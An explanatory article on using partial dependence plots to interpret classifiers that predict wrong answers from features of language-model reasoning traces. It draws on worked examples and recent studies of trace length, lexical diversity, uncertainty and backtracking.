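# Partial dependence plots for reading which reasoning-trace features predict failure in language models

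## How does a partial dependence plot read a predictor of failed reasoning?

A partial dependence plot (PDP) shows how a statistical model's average prediction changes when one of its inputs changes. People use these plots for models too complicated to understand from their equations, such as a collection of several hundred decision trees. In 2026, researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, applied the method to the text that language models write while working on a problem.

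Many language models now write a reasoning trace before they answer, which can include thousands of words of plans, partial results, corrections and dead ends. A reader often cannot tell from the trace whether the answer is right. So researchers train a small classifier, the failure predictor, on traces whose outcome they know. It takes features, which are numbers computed from a trace, and returns a probability that the final answer is wrong. A program can then flag doubtful answers and try again. The predictor may also contain some information about how reasoning goes wrong, but it usually consists of thousands of small rules, and nobody can tell by reading them whether, for example, a longer trace raises the predicted risk. A partial dependence plot (PDP) summarizes those rules as one curve per feature.

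### From a trace to a failure probability

In *Playing Psychic*, Fang, He and colleagues (2026) gave two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, programming problems whose answers a computer can check. In the CRUXEval benchmark, the model is given a short Python function and an input, and has to work out the output. In SAFIM it fills in a missing block of code, and in CodeLingua it translates a program into another programming language. Each attempt produces a reasoning trace and a final answer, which is marked right or wrong.

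The predictor takes numbers as input, so the next step converts each trace into a list of numbers called trace features. Some are counts, such as the number of words. Some are ratios, such as lexical diversity, which is the number of different words divided by the total number of words and is therefore low for repetitive traces. Others require additional language models to analyse the trace. Fang and colleagues first cut each trace into segments by rule, merging sentences until a signal such as "wait" or "alternatively" marked a turn. Gemini 2.0 Flash and Qwen3-235B then labelled each segment by its function, for example code analysis, high-level plan, or mental execution (stepping through the program by hand). The two models also arranged the segments into a thought-tree, in which each segment is attached to an earlier one that it continues, opposes or rephrases. There are 54 features in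 total, ten of which describe the tree, including its depth and branching.

Features labelled by another model include that model's labelling mistakes. A high share of mental execution means that the labelling model judged many segments to be mental execution, so the curve for that feature shows how the prediction changes with those judgements.

Other papers use different features. *Cognitive Profiling of LRMs' Reasoning Traces Using Bloom's Taxonomy* (2026) takes its labels from a scheme in education that sorts thinking into six levels. Its 43 features are the trace's length in tokens (words or pieces of words), the share of tokens at each level, and the 36 rates at which one level follows another. *Schoenfeld's Anatomy of Mathematical Reasoning by Language Models* (2025) uses eight kinds of episode instead of six levels, so it has 64 transition rates. *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model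 "Reasoning"* (2026) uses 30 features that don't depend on wording. They describe how uncertain the model was about its tokens early, midway and late in the trace, and whether that uncertainty rose or fell. The choice of features matters because a partial dependence plot can only show the effects of features that the researchers computed.

These three studies all fit a logistic regression, which has one coefficient per feature. The coefficient's sign already gives the direction of the relationship, so a plot would add little. Fang and colleagues trained random forests, which have no coefficients. *LLM Reasoning Predicts When Models Are Right* (2026) also used random forests, and its predictor works on the reasons that language models wrote for their labels of classroom talk.

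A random forest combines many decision trees. Each tree sorts traces with a series of yes-or-no questions about single features, such as whether a trace has more than 4,000 words or whether its diversity is below 0.30. Every trace ends up in a final group, called a leaf, and the tree's output for it is the share of training traces in that leaf that failed. A single tree is unstable because a small change in the training data can produce a very different set of questions. In *Random Forests*, Breiman (2001) grew many trees, each on a random sample drawn with replacement from the training data, and chose the feature for each question from a small random subset. The trees then make different mistakes, so combining them cancels part of the error.

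Breiman's trees each cast one vote for a class. The software library scikit-learn, which Fang and colleagues used, averages the trees' probabilities instead, as scikit-learn's *Ensemble methods* explains. Their forests have 50 trees, so the predicted chance of failure for a trace is the mean of 50 leaf shares. (They code a right answer as 1. The chance of failure is one minus the chance of success, and a curve for success is the same curve upside down.)

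### Friedman's curve

The plot comes from a paper that is mostly about something else. Friedman (2001), in *Greedy function approximation*, introduced gradient boosting, a way of building an accurate model out of many small trees, and then needed some way to look inside the result. One can draw a function of a single variable as a line and a function of two as a surface. Nobody can draw a function of 54. Friedman's answer was to pick one variable, or two, and average over the rest:

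PD_j(v) = (1/n) Σ_i f(v, x_{i,−j})

Here f is the failure predictor, j is the feature of interest, v is a value for it, and n is the number of traces. The term x_{i,−j} stands for all the other features of trace i, at their recorded values. Greenwell (2017), in *pdp*, sets out the computation, which for word count goes like this:

1. Choose a list of word counts, say from 500 to 10,000 in steps of 500.
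2. Take the first of them. Copy the whole table of traces and overwrite the word-count column with that value in every row, leaving the other columns alone.
3. Run the predictor on every row of the altered copy.
4. Average the results. This average is the height of the curve at that word count.
5. Do the same for each remaining word count, and join the points.

The procedure changes only numbers in a table, without retraining the predictor or having a language model write new traces. With 640 traces and 20 word-count values, it requires 12,800 predictions, which a forest of 50 trees makes quickly. Analysts with more data use fewer values or a random subset of rows. Skipping the averaging in step 4 gives a separate curve for each trace, called an individual conditional expectation (ICE) curve. The PDP is the mean of these curves.

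Curves from tree models rise and fall in small steps because a tree's output changes only at its split thresholds. Friedman's plots have tick marks along the bottom at the feature's deciles to show where the data are. Greenwell advises against drawing conclusions from parts of a curve outside the range of these marks.

According to Friedman, the average is a useful summary if the shape of the relationship does not depend too strongly on the other variables, and a set of such plots can seldom describe a model completely. But the method requires only f's predictions, so it works for any predictor, including neural networks.

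### Four traces by hand

Suppose there are four traces and two features. The predictor starts from 0.2, adds 0.3 if the trace has more than 4,000 words, and another 0.3 if its lexical diversity is below 0.30. The last two columns of the table show steps 2 to 4 for a short and a long word count.

| Trace | Words | Diversity | Prediction as recorded | Words set to 2,000 | Words set to 6,000 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
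| A | 1,000 | 0.50 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| B | 2,000 | 0.40 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| C | 6,000 | 0.25 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| D | 8,000 | 0.20 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Average | | | 0.5 | 0.35 | 0.65 |

The PDP for word count is therefore flat at 0.35, jumps at 4,000 words, and is flat again at 0.65.

A more obvious alternative to the PDP is the conditional average curve, which averages the predictor's output over only the traces that actually have a given word count. It is 0.2 for the two short traces and 0.8 for the two long ones, so it rises by 0.6, while the PDP rises by 0.3.

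The missing 0.3 comes from diversity. Both long traces also have low diversity, so moving along the conditional curve from short traces to long ones changes both word count and diversity, and both changes raise the prediction. The PDP uses the same four diversity values at every point. Half of them are below 0.30, which adds 0.15 to the average at both ends, so the difference between the ends is due to word count alone.

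So the PDP recovers exactly the 0.3 that the predictor's rule assigns to length. The same holds for any additive predictor. If f is the sum of a part that depends on word count and a part that depends on everything else, averaging over the traces turns the second part into a constant, so the PDP is the word-count part shifted up or down. If f is the product of two such parts, the PDP is the word-count part times a constant, and the curve is flat if that constant is zero. Zhao and Hastie (2019), in *Causal Interpretations of Black-Box Models*, identify this recovery of the word-count part as the property that motivated the PDP, and note that the conditional average lacks it.

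The conditional average can differ from the PDP when features are correlated. *Model Interpretation* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2018) works out both curves for two features with a joint normal distribution, where x₂ rises by β on average when x₁ rises by one. For the predictor x₁ + x₂, the PDP of x₁ is a line of slope 1, which matches the predictor's response to x₁, while the conditional average has slope 1 + β. If β = −1, the conditional average is flat even though the predictor responds to x₁ everywhere. For the product x₁x₂, the PDP is a straight line and the conditional average is a parabola. When the features are independent, β is zero and the two curves coincide.

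The conditional average is still useful. Liu and colleagues also show that, for a predictor that returns the true probabilities, it equals the average outcome at each value of the feature. For trace length, this is the failure rate among traces of a given length, which one could calculate without a predictor by sorting traces into bins by length and finding the share that failed in each. Someone who knows only that a trace has 8,000 words and wants to know how likely it is to have failed needs this curve, which gives 0.8. The PDP instead shows how the predictor uses the word count.

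A PDP describes the predictor rather than the traces, as a second predictor shows. It ignores length, starts from 0.2, and adds 0.6 when diversity is below 0.30. On the four recorded traces it returns 0.2, 0.2, 0.8 and 0.8, the same as the first predictor, so no measurement on these traces could favour one over the other. Its conditional average for word count still climbs from 0.2 to 0.8, but its PDP for word count is flat at 0.5, whereas the first predictor's PDP rises.

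The two predictors differ only on combinations missing from the data, such as a 6,000-word trace with a diversity of 0.50. The PDP still includes these combinations in its average, so it relies on extrapolation. Scikit-learn's *Partial Dependence and Individual Conditional Expectation plots* warns that the method creates absurd data points when features are correlated. Whether the rise in a PDP also means that length causes failure is a separate question, which Zhao and Hastie say depends on assumptions about which variables influence which.

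For tree models, Friedman gave a shortcut for computing partial dependence that needs no pass over the data, but it can move the curve towards the conditional average. To find the curve's height at 6,000 words, the program walks down each tree. At a split on word count, it follows the branch for 6,000. At any other split, it follows both branches and weights each by the share of training traces that took it from that split. If a tree splits on length first and diversity afterwards, the weights for high and low diversity on the long side are therefore shares among long traces, not among all traces. scikit-learn calls the shortcut "recursion" and the full calculation "brute", and uses the shortcut by default for tree models that support it. Its documentation says to expect the two to disagree when features are correlated. A careful study of trace features would state which method it used.

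### Two features at once

The same method works for a pair of features. The analyst overwrites both columns with each combination of values on a grid, averages the predictions for each combination, and draws the averages as a surface or a coloured map. With more than two features, the plot becomes hard to read, and each added feature multiplies the number of predictions required.

Unlike the single curve, the pair can show an interaction, where the effect of one feature depends on the value of another. For example, a third predictor for the four traces starts from 0.2 and adds 0.6 only if a trace is both long and low in diversity. Its outputs on the recorded traces are again 0.2, 0.2, 0.8 and 0.8. With every word count set to 2,000, no trace counts as long, and the average is 0.2. With every word count set to 6,000, only traces C and D get the extra 0.6, so the average is 0.5. The PDP for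 word count rises by 0.3, as it did for the first predictor, which treats length and diversity separately.

On the two-feature grid the difference is plain:

| | First predictor, high diversity | First predictor, low diversity | Third predictor, high diversity | Third predictor, low diversity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Short trace | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Long trace | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.8 |

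In the first predictor, length adds 0.3 regardless of diversity. In the third, it adds nothing for a varied trace and 0.6 for a repetitive one. An engineer who wanted to stop long traces early would act differently in the two cases, but nothing in the single curve would prompt them to check for the difference.

Friedman found a pattern like this in real data. He modelled the titanium content of 13,317 garnets from the concentrations of other elements and the geological setting. In the joint partial dependence plot for gallium and zirconium, predicted titanium hardly changed with either element when the other was at its lowest, and changed more as the other increased.

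With 54 features there are 1,431 possible pairs, so an analyst has to choose which to plot. Friedman advises grouping influential features that interact in complicated ways. To check whether a grouping leaves much out, he suggests computing two partial dependences, one on the chosen features and one on all the remaining features, and seeing how closely their sum or product follows the predictor's output over the training data. A close match means that the chosen features act more or less on their own, and that their plot shows nearly all of their effect on the prediction.

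### Probability or log-odds

The vertical axis can show the predictor's output, a probability p, or a transformation of it. Many statistical tools use the log-odds, log(p / (1 − p)), which is 0 at an even chance and grows without limit as p approaches 1. Friedman's curves for classifiers use a logarithmic scale of this kind. Greenwell describes the usual version, which takes the logarithm of each class's probability and subtracts the mean of those logarithms over all classes. With two classes, right and wrong, the result is half the log-odds. This version is still the default in the current release of Greenwell's package, with probability as an option, according to R-universe's *Introduction to pdp*. Fang and colleagues plot the failure probability itself.

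A PDP can have different shapes on the log-odds and probability scales because equal steps on one are unequal steps on the other. Adding 1 to the log-odds raises a predicted probability of 0.50 to about 0.73, but raises one of 0.95 only to about 0.98. If a predictor adds the same amount of log-odds for every extra thousand words, its PDP for length is a straight line on the log-odds scale. On the probability scale the line becomes a curve that flattens towards the top, and a reader might conclude that length stops mattering beyond some point, even though each extra thousand words still adds the same log-odds.

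Because a PDP averages predictions, switching from probability to log-odds can change the direction of the curve as well as the units on its axis. For example, if making two traces longer moves the first prediction from 0.50 to 0.60 and the second from 0.99 to 0.95, the average probability rises from 0.745 to 0.775. The average log-odds falls from about 2.30 to about 1.67, because the step from 0.99 to 0.95 is very large in log-odds. The PDP therefore rises on the probability scale and falls on the log-odds scale, although both curves correctly average the same four predictions.

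The recovery property also depends on the scale. A predictor that is additive in log-odds, such as a logistic regression, is generally not additive in probability, so the PDP recovers its parts exactly on the log-odds scale but only approximately on the probability scale. Probability is the natural scale for a forest, because a forest averages probabilities and can return exactly 0 or 1, where the log-odds are infinite. It also shows what most readers want to know, which is how many more answers out of a hundred are predicted to be wrong. Descriptions of a curve as "steep" or "levelling" can be compared across two studies only if both curves use the same scale.

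### Importance scores and SHAP values

Papers on trace features usually print a ranking of features by importance next to the plots. An importance score measures how much the predictor relies on a feature, but not the direction of the feature's effect. Breiman's version is the rise in error rate after shuffling one feature's values among traces that a tree did not train on. In the forest that Fang and colleagues trained on QwQ-32B's CRUXEval traces, lexical diversity has the highest score, at 13.7 per cent of the total. Readers need the partial dependence curve to see whether repetitive traces fail more or less often, and whether the risk changes gradually or all at once. Friedman uses the scores to choose which features to plot, and Fang and colleagues likewise plot the top six for each predictor.

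Both can understate how much a quantity matters when it appears twice in the feature list. The same forest has one feature for the logarithm of the word count and another for the logarithm of the trace's length, with scores of 7.0 and 6.3 per cent. When two features carry nearly the same information, some trees use one and some use the other. Overwriting the word count then changes the predictions of only the trees that use it, so each feature's PDP shows only part of the effect of length.

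SHAP (Shapley additive explanations) values divide the gap between the prediction for a single trace and the average prediction among the features. Under the first predictor, trace D gets 0.8 against an average of 0.5, and the gap of 0.3 splits evenly into 0.15 for its length and 0.15 for its low diversity. Trace A gets −0.15 for each feature. The SHAP values for word count therefore differ by 0.3 between A and D, which is the height of the step in the PDP. For an additive predictor, this agreement is exact if the SHAP calculation fills in missing features from the whole set of traces, as the PDP does. When features interact, two traces with the same word count can have different SHAP values for it, while the PDP has a single height at that point.

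## Which trace features have been found to go with failure?

Fang and colleagues drew partial dependence plots for six failure predictors, all for programming tasks. The predicted chance of failure was higher for longer traces with more segments and lower for traces with a more varied vocabulary. Other researchers have related similar features to failure through regression coefficients, matched comparisons and uncertainty scores, mostly on mathematics and logic tasks. In much of this work, wrong answers come with more hesitant or repetitive traces. The effects of length, checking and code analysis depend on the task or on which models are compared.

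### Single programs and chains of programs

Fang and colleagues chose tasks where the model has to work out what existing code does. CRUXEval has 800 tasks, SAFIM has 17,720 and CodeLingua has 1,700. The researchers used only the SAFIM tasks in which a whole block of code is missing.

They then made harder tasks by chaining programs, using the output of one as the input of the next when the types match. For example, one function takes text and returns "space" or "no", and another takes text and returns a list of character counts. The model has to predict the list that the second function returns when given the first function's output. The original tasks are level 1, and chains of two and three programs are levels 2 and 3. A computer can still check the answers by running the programs, and a new chain is unlikely to be in a model's training data.

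Chaining lowered accuracy most on SAFIM, where DeepSeek-R1 fell from 69 per cent on single programs to 17 per cent on pairs, and QwQ-32B fell from 49 to 13 per cent. On CRUXEval, R1 fell from 94 to 79 per cent. On CodeLingua, the effect depended on the languages. R1 translated chains of three Python programs into C slightly better than single ones (85 against 82 per cent), whereas QwQ's success rate for translating Java into Fortran fell from 42 to 11 per cent.

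When Fang and colleagues read failed traces from the chained SAFIM tasks, they found two main patterns. In some, the model lost track of the values passed from one function to the next. In others, it repeated itself until it ran out of tokens. One trace ends by repeating "Hmm. Alternatively, perhaps the code is correct and the error is not there". A looping trace is long, has many segments and uses few different words, so a single kind of breakdown can change several trace features at once.

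A language model builds the thought-tree, receiving one segment at a time along with the tree so far. Each segment is labeled as code analysis, mental execution, high-level plan, bug fixing, test generation, language mapping (finding the equivalent of a construct in another programming language) or "empty". The labels don't affect the shape of the tree. Fang and colleagues print a CRUXEval trace of only six segments for a pair of functions. The first segment restates the task and is labeled empty, the next two step through the functions by hand, and the last three are code analysis, a remark about a bug that never runs, and the answer. Their example for a chain of three SAFIM programs has 65 segments.

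The features fall into three groups. Ten features describe the tree. A second group describes the raw text, with features such as length, lexical diversity, the proportion of code, and the frequency of words that signal backtracking, progress or success. The third group measures how much of the trace has each label.

Fang and colleagues trained a separate forest for each of the six combinations of benchmark and model, using 80 per cent of the level 1 traces. They tested each forest on the remaining level 1 traces and on traces from the chains. The curves therefore describe forests trained only on single programs. These forests classified between 65 and 89 per cent of the test traces correctly, though high accuracy is easier to reach where one outcome is much more common than the other.

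### What the curves show

The table lists the six features that Fang and colleagues plotted for each forest, with each feature's percentage of that forest's total importance.

| Forest | Six most important features |
| --- | --- |
| CRUXEval, R1 | segments 8.8, word count 8.6, mental execution 7.8, lexical diversity 7.1, internal nodes 6.7, analysis rate 4.6 |
| CRUXEval, QwQ | lexical diversity 13.7, word count 7.0, length 6.3, ratio of progress to backtracking 5.9, success words 4.6, question rate 4.2 |
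| SAFIM, R1 | length 10.4, word count 8.7, lexical diversity 6.9, segments 4.6, nodes 4.5, internal nodes 4.2 |
| SAFIM, QwQ | length 13.1, lexical diversity 10.4, word count 9.5, nodes 5.5, internal nodes 4.5, segments 4.3 |
| CodeLingua, R1 | average segment length 11.5, code analysis 7.2, Fortran task 6.6, language mapping 5.7, depth per node 5.4, code density 5.0 |
| CodeLingua, QwQ | depth per node 11.0, segments 7.3, nodes 7.1, high-level plan 6.7, code analysis 6.7, branching 4.8 |

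The predicted chance of failure rises with word count, length, and the number of segments, nodes and internal nodes (segments with at least one other segment below them). It falls as lexical diversity increases. Fang and colleagues present these features as common to the benchmarks, but the pattern appears mainly in CRUXEval and SAFIM. Word count and lexical diversity are among the top six features in all four CRUXEval and SAFIM forests, but in neither CodeLingua forest.

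The curves for segments and nodes largely show the effect of length again. Each segment becomes a node, so the two counts carry almost the same information, and both grow with the amount of text. Fang and colleagues, however, take these curves as evidence that the structure of a trace predicts failure.

The CodeLingua results are more informative about structure. Deep trees go with success there, and heavily branching trees go with failure. In a deep tree, each segment builds on the one before, while in a heavily branching tree the model keeps starting again from the same point. The feature behind this result is depth divided by the number of nodes, so it depends less on tree size than a plain count does. It still depends partly on size, because the ratio drops whenever a tree gains nodes without getting deeper.

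Some curves are specific to one task. On CRUXEval, a high share of mental execution goes with failure, and that share also rises strongly with word count. Fang and colleagues interpret this as overthinking, in which the model simulates a simple function at needless length. The same curve would also appear if some functions were harder and took more steps to work through. On CodeLingua, a lot of high-level planning goes with failure for QwQ, and a high density of code in the trace goes with success.

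One of the features for R1 on CodeLingua records whether the task is a translation into Fortran, which is a property of the task rather than the trace. R1 got 58 per cent of single Java-to-Fortran translations right, against 94 per cent for Java to C, so the forest can use this feature to identify hard tasks.

The plots also leave out more than half of each forest's total feature importance. The six plotted features account for 39 to 47 per cent of it, depending on the forest.

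### Why code analysis points both ways

The most striking difference between benchmarks is in code analysis. On CRUXEval, a higher rate of analysis goes with a lower predicted chance of failure. On CodeLingua, frequent code-analysis segments are strongly associated with failure for both models. To explain these results, Fang and colleagues say that attention to the code itself leads to right answers on CRUXEval, and suggest that on CodeLingua the model gets stuck describing the source program instead of translating it.

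This explanation fits the two tasks. To predict a function's output, the model mostly has to understand the function. To translate a program, it also has to write a new one, and time spent on the original leaves less time for that. A larger share for analysis also means a smaller share for something else, which may be stepping through the code by hand on CRUXEval and work on the target language on CodeLingua.

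But the two curves plot different measurements. The CRUXEval feature is the analysis rate, which Fang and colleagues describe as statements that refer directly to the code. The CodeLingua feature comes from the segments that a language model labelled as code analysis. A trace could score high on one and low on the other. The CRUXEval result also comes from only one forest, because analysis rate is among the top six features for R1 but not for QwQ. R1 got only about 47 of the 800 functions wrong, so that forest was trained on few failures.

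The change of sign may be real, but confirming it would require measuring the same feature on both benchmarks for both models. Until then, it would be risky to apply a rule from translation, such as "flag traces with a lot of code analysis", to other programming tasks.

### How many features the forests need

Fang and colleagues also trained forests on random subsets of 1, 5, 10 or 20 of the 54 features, drawing ten subsets of each size, and compared them with forests trained on all 54. With a single feature, accuracy varied widely between draws (standard deviation 0.05 to 0.22) because some features are far more useful than others. Accuracy mostly stopped improving at 10 to 20 features, so many of the features must carry overlapping information.

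One of two fixed feature subsets contained only nine length features. A forest using this subset was much less accurate than the full forest on QwQ's SAFIM chains, and the gap on its CRUXEval chains widened as the chains got longer. One likely reason is that a forest learns its length thresholds from single programs, and a trace that is unusually long for one program may be normal for three.

The other subset contained the 44 features that do not describe the tree. With this subset, Fang and colleagues report a loss of accuracy for R1 on SAFIM, and they conclude that the full set is necessary to avoid such losses. This is a fair precaution, but the result also suggests that for most of the six combinations, the text and the labels already contain most of the information needed for the forest's predictions. The tree may hold more information than ten summary numbers can capture. *What Makes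 a Good Reasoning Chain?* (2025), an earlier study that turned traces into trees, applied graph neural networks to whole trees to look for patterns of exploration, backtracking and verification that predict correctness.

### How well features separate right from wrong

Most other studies report the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, instead of accuracy. It is the probability that a randomly chosen failed trace gets a higher predicted risk than a randomly chosen correct one. Suppose a predictor gives two failed traces risks of 0.8 and 0.4, and three correct traces risks of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1. The failed trace has the higher risk in five of the six possible pairs of a failed and a correct trace, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. An AUROC below 0.5 means the predictor gives the correct trace the higher risk more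 often than the failed one.

A change in the share of failures does not by itself change the AUROC, which makes it easier to compare datasets. But Thoria, Jafari and colleagues point out in *How Language Models Fail* (2026) that the AUROC can mislead when failures are rare, because it can stay high even though many of the traces that the predictor flags are correct.

In *CoRA*, Xiong, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested how well wording alone predicts failure by fitting a logistic regression to simple features such as length, number of steps, lexical diversity, repeated three-word phrases, the density of digits, and words that signal hedging ("maybe") or backtracking ("wait"). They used three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters and 500 questions from each of three multiple-choice benchmarks, MathQA (mathematics), MedQA (medicine) and OpenBookQA (elementary science). *Tracing Uncertainty in Language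 Model "Reasoning"* applied its 30 uncertainty features to GSM8K (school mathematics problems) and ProntoQA (small logic puzzles). A third source, the personal project page *Cross-Domain Behavior of CoT Surface Features*, combines measures of the model's confidence with features such as how often the model reflects on its work.

| Source | Features | Task | AUROC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Xiong and colleagues | wording | mathematics (MathQA) | 0.59 to 0.85 |
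| Xiong and colleagues | wording | medicine (MedQA) | 0.50 to 0.61 |
| Xiong and colleagues | wording | science (OpenBookQA) | 0.48 to 0.63 |
| *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"* | uncertainty | mathematics (GSM8K) | 0.73 to 0.81 |
| *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"* | uncertainty | logic (ProntoQA) | 0.52 to 0.80 |
| *Cross-Domain Behavior of CoT Surface Features* | mixed | mathematics | 0.98 |
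| *Cross-Domain Behavior of CoT Surface Features* | mixed | science | 0.84 |
| *Cross-Domain Behavior of CoT Surface Features* | mixed | coding | 0.41 |

The rows come from different models and questions, so a higher number does not necessarily mean better features. Within each source, though, mathematics gives the clearest results. In Xiong and colleagues' study, 18 of the 24 results for medicine and science lie between 0.50 and 0.60, which is close to guessing. They suggest that these answers depend more on factual knowledge. A model can write as smoothly about a drug's side effects when it gets them wrong as when it gets them right, whereas a calculation that goes wrong often leaves visible signs.

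The AUROC depends on the language model's training as well as the task. For Qwen2.5 7B on MathQA, it was 0.67 before any further training, 0.59 after reinforcement learning that rewarded only correct answers, and 0.74 after training that also rewarded well-supported explanations. A failure predictor may therefore need to be retrained, and its partial dependence plots redrawn, whenever the language model changes.

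The coding result on the project page seems to conflict with that of Fang and colleagues, who used forests to find usable signals in programming traces. The project also tried 83 further features and several other kinds of classifier on its coding problems without finding a reliable predictor. But the project is small, and its features and model differ from those of Fang and colleagues, so the contrast mostly shows that success with trace features on one set of coding tasks may not carry over to another.

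### Uncertainty

Among the features with a consistent direction, the model's uncertainty about its next token has the strongest evidence. *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"* reports that, in all five small models tested (0.5 to 8 billion parameters), most measures of uncertainty were higher in wrong traces than in correct ones at the beginning, middle and end. Uncertainty also fell less during wrong traces. (The paper's discussion section reports the opposite slope, but its abstract and detailed comparison agree on this direction.) Much of the signal appears early in the trace. On GSM8K, the first 300 tokens gave an AUROC of 0.80, compared with 0.81 for the full trace.

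Other parts of the profile vary by model. In Llama 3.1, uncertainty followed a straight line more closely over correct traces than over wrong ones, while the reverse was true in the models with special training for reasoning. Uncertainty was generally higher for wrong answers, but it was lower on one of the six measures, which estimates how well the training data support the final answer. For Qwen 2.5, the same 30 features predicted failure with an AUROC of 0.81 on GSM8K but 0.52 on ProntoQA.

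Thoria and colleagues suggest why the timing matters by distinguishing two kinds of failure across 23 combinations of model and dataset. In "committed failure", the model settles on a wrong approach early, and its uncertainty in the first part of the trace predicts failure better than its uncertainty over the whole trace. In "persistent uncertainty", the model never settles, and its uncertainty predicts failure better as more of the trace is included. They correctly predicted which pattern would appear for 20 of the 23 combinations. Averaging uncertainty over the whole trace would make committed failure harder to detect, because it mixes the informative early tokens with many later ones.

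Some uncertainty scores also change with trace length simply because of how they are calculated. *U-Space* (2026) lengthened a model's trace by inserting counting sequences unrelated to the question, while keeping the answer the same. Scores that add up uncertainty over tokens rose, because every extra token adds to the total. Scores that average over tokens moved towards the typical value for the counting sequence. A partial dependence curve for total uncertainty therefore partly reflects trace length.

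### Length

Longer traces fail more often in most of the studies on mathematics and code. *Schoenfeld's Anatomy of Mathematical Reasoning by Language Models* fits a logistic regression to 500 traces by five models on competition problems. The regression uses a lasso penalty, which shrinks all coefficients and sets the least useful ones to zero. The coefficient for the total number of tokens is −0.36, so an increase of one standard deviation lowers the log-odds of a correct answer by 0.36 and the odds by about 30 per cent.

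Part of that coefficient could come from pooling the five models. Their average trace length on these problems ranged from about 9,250 tokens for DeepSeek-R1 to 12,900 for Qwen3-32B. If the models with longer traces were also less accurate, length would predict failure in the pooled data even if it were unrelated to failure within each model. Fang and colleagues avoid this problem by training a separate forest for each model.

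In *The Tell-Tale Trace*, Sourav and Balwani (2026) show how much the choice of models can matter. They gave five models Boolean satisfiability problems, where the question is whether some assignment of true and false to a set of variables makes every clause in a formula true. They chose the difficulty separately for each model so that it got between 30 and 90 per cent of the problems right. Then they looked for cases where two models received the same formula and prompt but only one answered correctly.

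The table compares wrong traces from Llama3-8B with correct traces from Qwen3-14B, a model from another family, and Llama3-70B, a larger model from the same family as Llama3-8B. The cycle rate measures how often the trace returns to a recent pattern of steps, and transition entropy measures how varied the sequence of steps is.

| Feature | Llama3-8B, wrong | Qwen3-14B, right | Llama3-8B, wrong | Llama3-70B, right |
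| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Length in characters | 3,294 | 7,936 | 3,555 | 2,284 |
| Share of checking sentences | 0.61 | 0.49 | 0.61 | 0.64 |
| Share of backtracking sentences | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| Cycle rate | 0.56 | 0.45 | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| Transition entropy | 0.58 | 0.85 | 0.57 | 0.60 |

The wrong traces are less than half as long as Qwen's correct traces, but about 50% longer than the larger Llama's correct traces. Qwen's traces are generally longer than Llama's, so a comparison between the two mixes this difference in length with the effect of getting the answer wrong.

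Whether longer reasoning predicts failure also depends on the task. *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition* (2026) fits regressions to features of models' written text. It finds that longer reasoning predicts wrong answers on mathematics, but the coefficients for length are near zero on tasks that require retrieving facts. The length of the passage in which the model judges how confident it is predicts errors on every benchmark.

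### Repetition and vocabulary

Fang and colleagues' curves for lexical diversity suggest that repetitive traces are riskier. But lexical diversity also depends on length. As a text gets longer, it reuses more words, so its lexical diversity usually falls even if the model isn't repeating its reasoning.

*Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist* (2026) reports regressions that hold trace length constant and account for differences between models and between problems. Correct traces had a lexical diversity 0.041 higher than wrong ones on the Cortes problem set and 0.004 lower on the H-ARC set. Both differences are statistically significant, although the second is tiny. Repeated five-word phrases were clearly more common in wrong traces on Cortes, while on H-ARC the difference was slightly in the opposite direction and could be due to chance. So with length held constant, vocabulary is not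 always linked to success, and when it is, the link can be very small.

A trace can also repeat the same kinds of step in different words. Sourav and Balwani found that wrong traces did this more often, and with less variety in the order of the steps. They describe the pattern as a collapse into verification: the model starts checking clauses early, keeps checking in the same way, and answers too soon. It still mentions about as many of the clauses as a successful model does.

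Sourav and Balwani call repetition and reduced variety the robust part of their result because both also appear within the Llama family. But the differences there are very small, 0.01 for cycle rate and 0.03 for entropy. When they compared right and wrong traces by the same model, both effects varied from model to model. Only backtracking was consistently higher in wrong traces.

### Exploring, checking and going back

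A count of backtracking steps is a crude measure because a model may backtrack either when it has caught a mistake or when it is lost. Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi (2026), in *The Shape of Overthinking*, studied when backtracking occurred in 6,000 Qwen3-8B traces on problems from the AIME, an American mathematics competition. Isolated backtracking early in a trace was often compatible with a right answer. Wrong traces more often had serious, sustained backtracking clustered towards the end. A PDP for the total number of backtracks would not separate the two kinds, so it could be nearly flat even though the timing predicts the outcome.

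The lasso coefficients in *Schoenfeld's Anatomy of Mathematical Reasoning by Language Models* show a similar dependence on context. Negative coefficients go with failure, and the largest in magnitude, −0.54, is for the share of exploration, meaning sentences where the model tries out ideas without committing to them. When an exploring sentence is followed by a short pause to take stock, such as "Wait" or "Let me think", the coefficient is +0.41, and when it is followed by renewed analysis, +0.31. The coefficient is −0.45 when the model goes straight from exploring to checking, and −0.41 when it goes straight to an answer. The overall share of checking, however, has a positive coefficient, +0.21. On these problems, checking seems to go with success in general, but with failure when the model has nothing settled to check.

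These numbers are somewhat uncertain, though the signs of the largest coefficients are more believable than their exact ranking. GPT-5 assigned the labels and agreed with human annotators on 86 per cent of sentences, which is good but leaves room for error in the rarer transitions. The regression used only 500 traces and kept 50 of its roughly 75 features, and the paper gives no accuracy or AUROC for it.

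Several of the studies use features that reflect hesitant language. The annotation guide behind the exploration label lists phrases such as "maybe" and "perhaps", so the share of a trace labeled exploration partly measures hedging. In *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist*, wrong traces on H-ARC had more hedging words relative to their length. The estimate for Cortes is in the same direction but is too uncertain to add much evidence. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) uses related features, including growing hedging and irregular step lengths, to capture whether a trace "settles". It treats overall length as secondary because a correct trace can be long or short.

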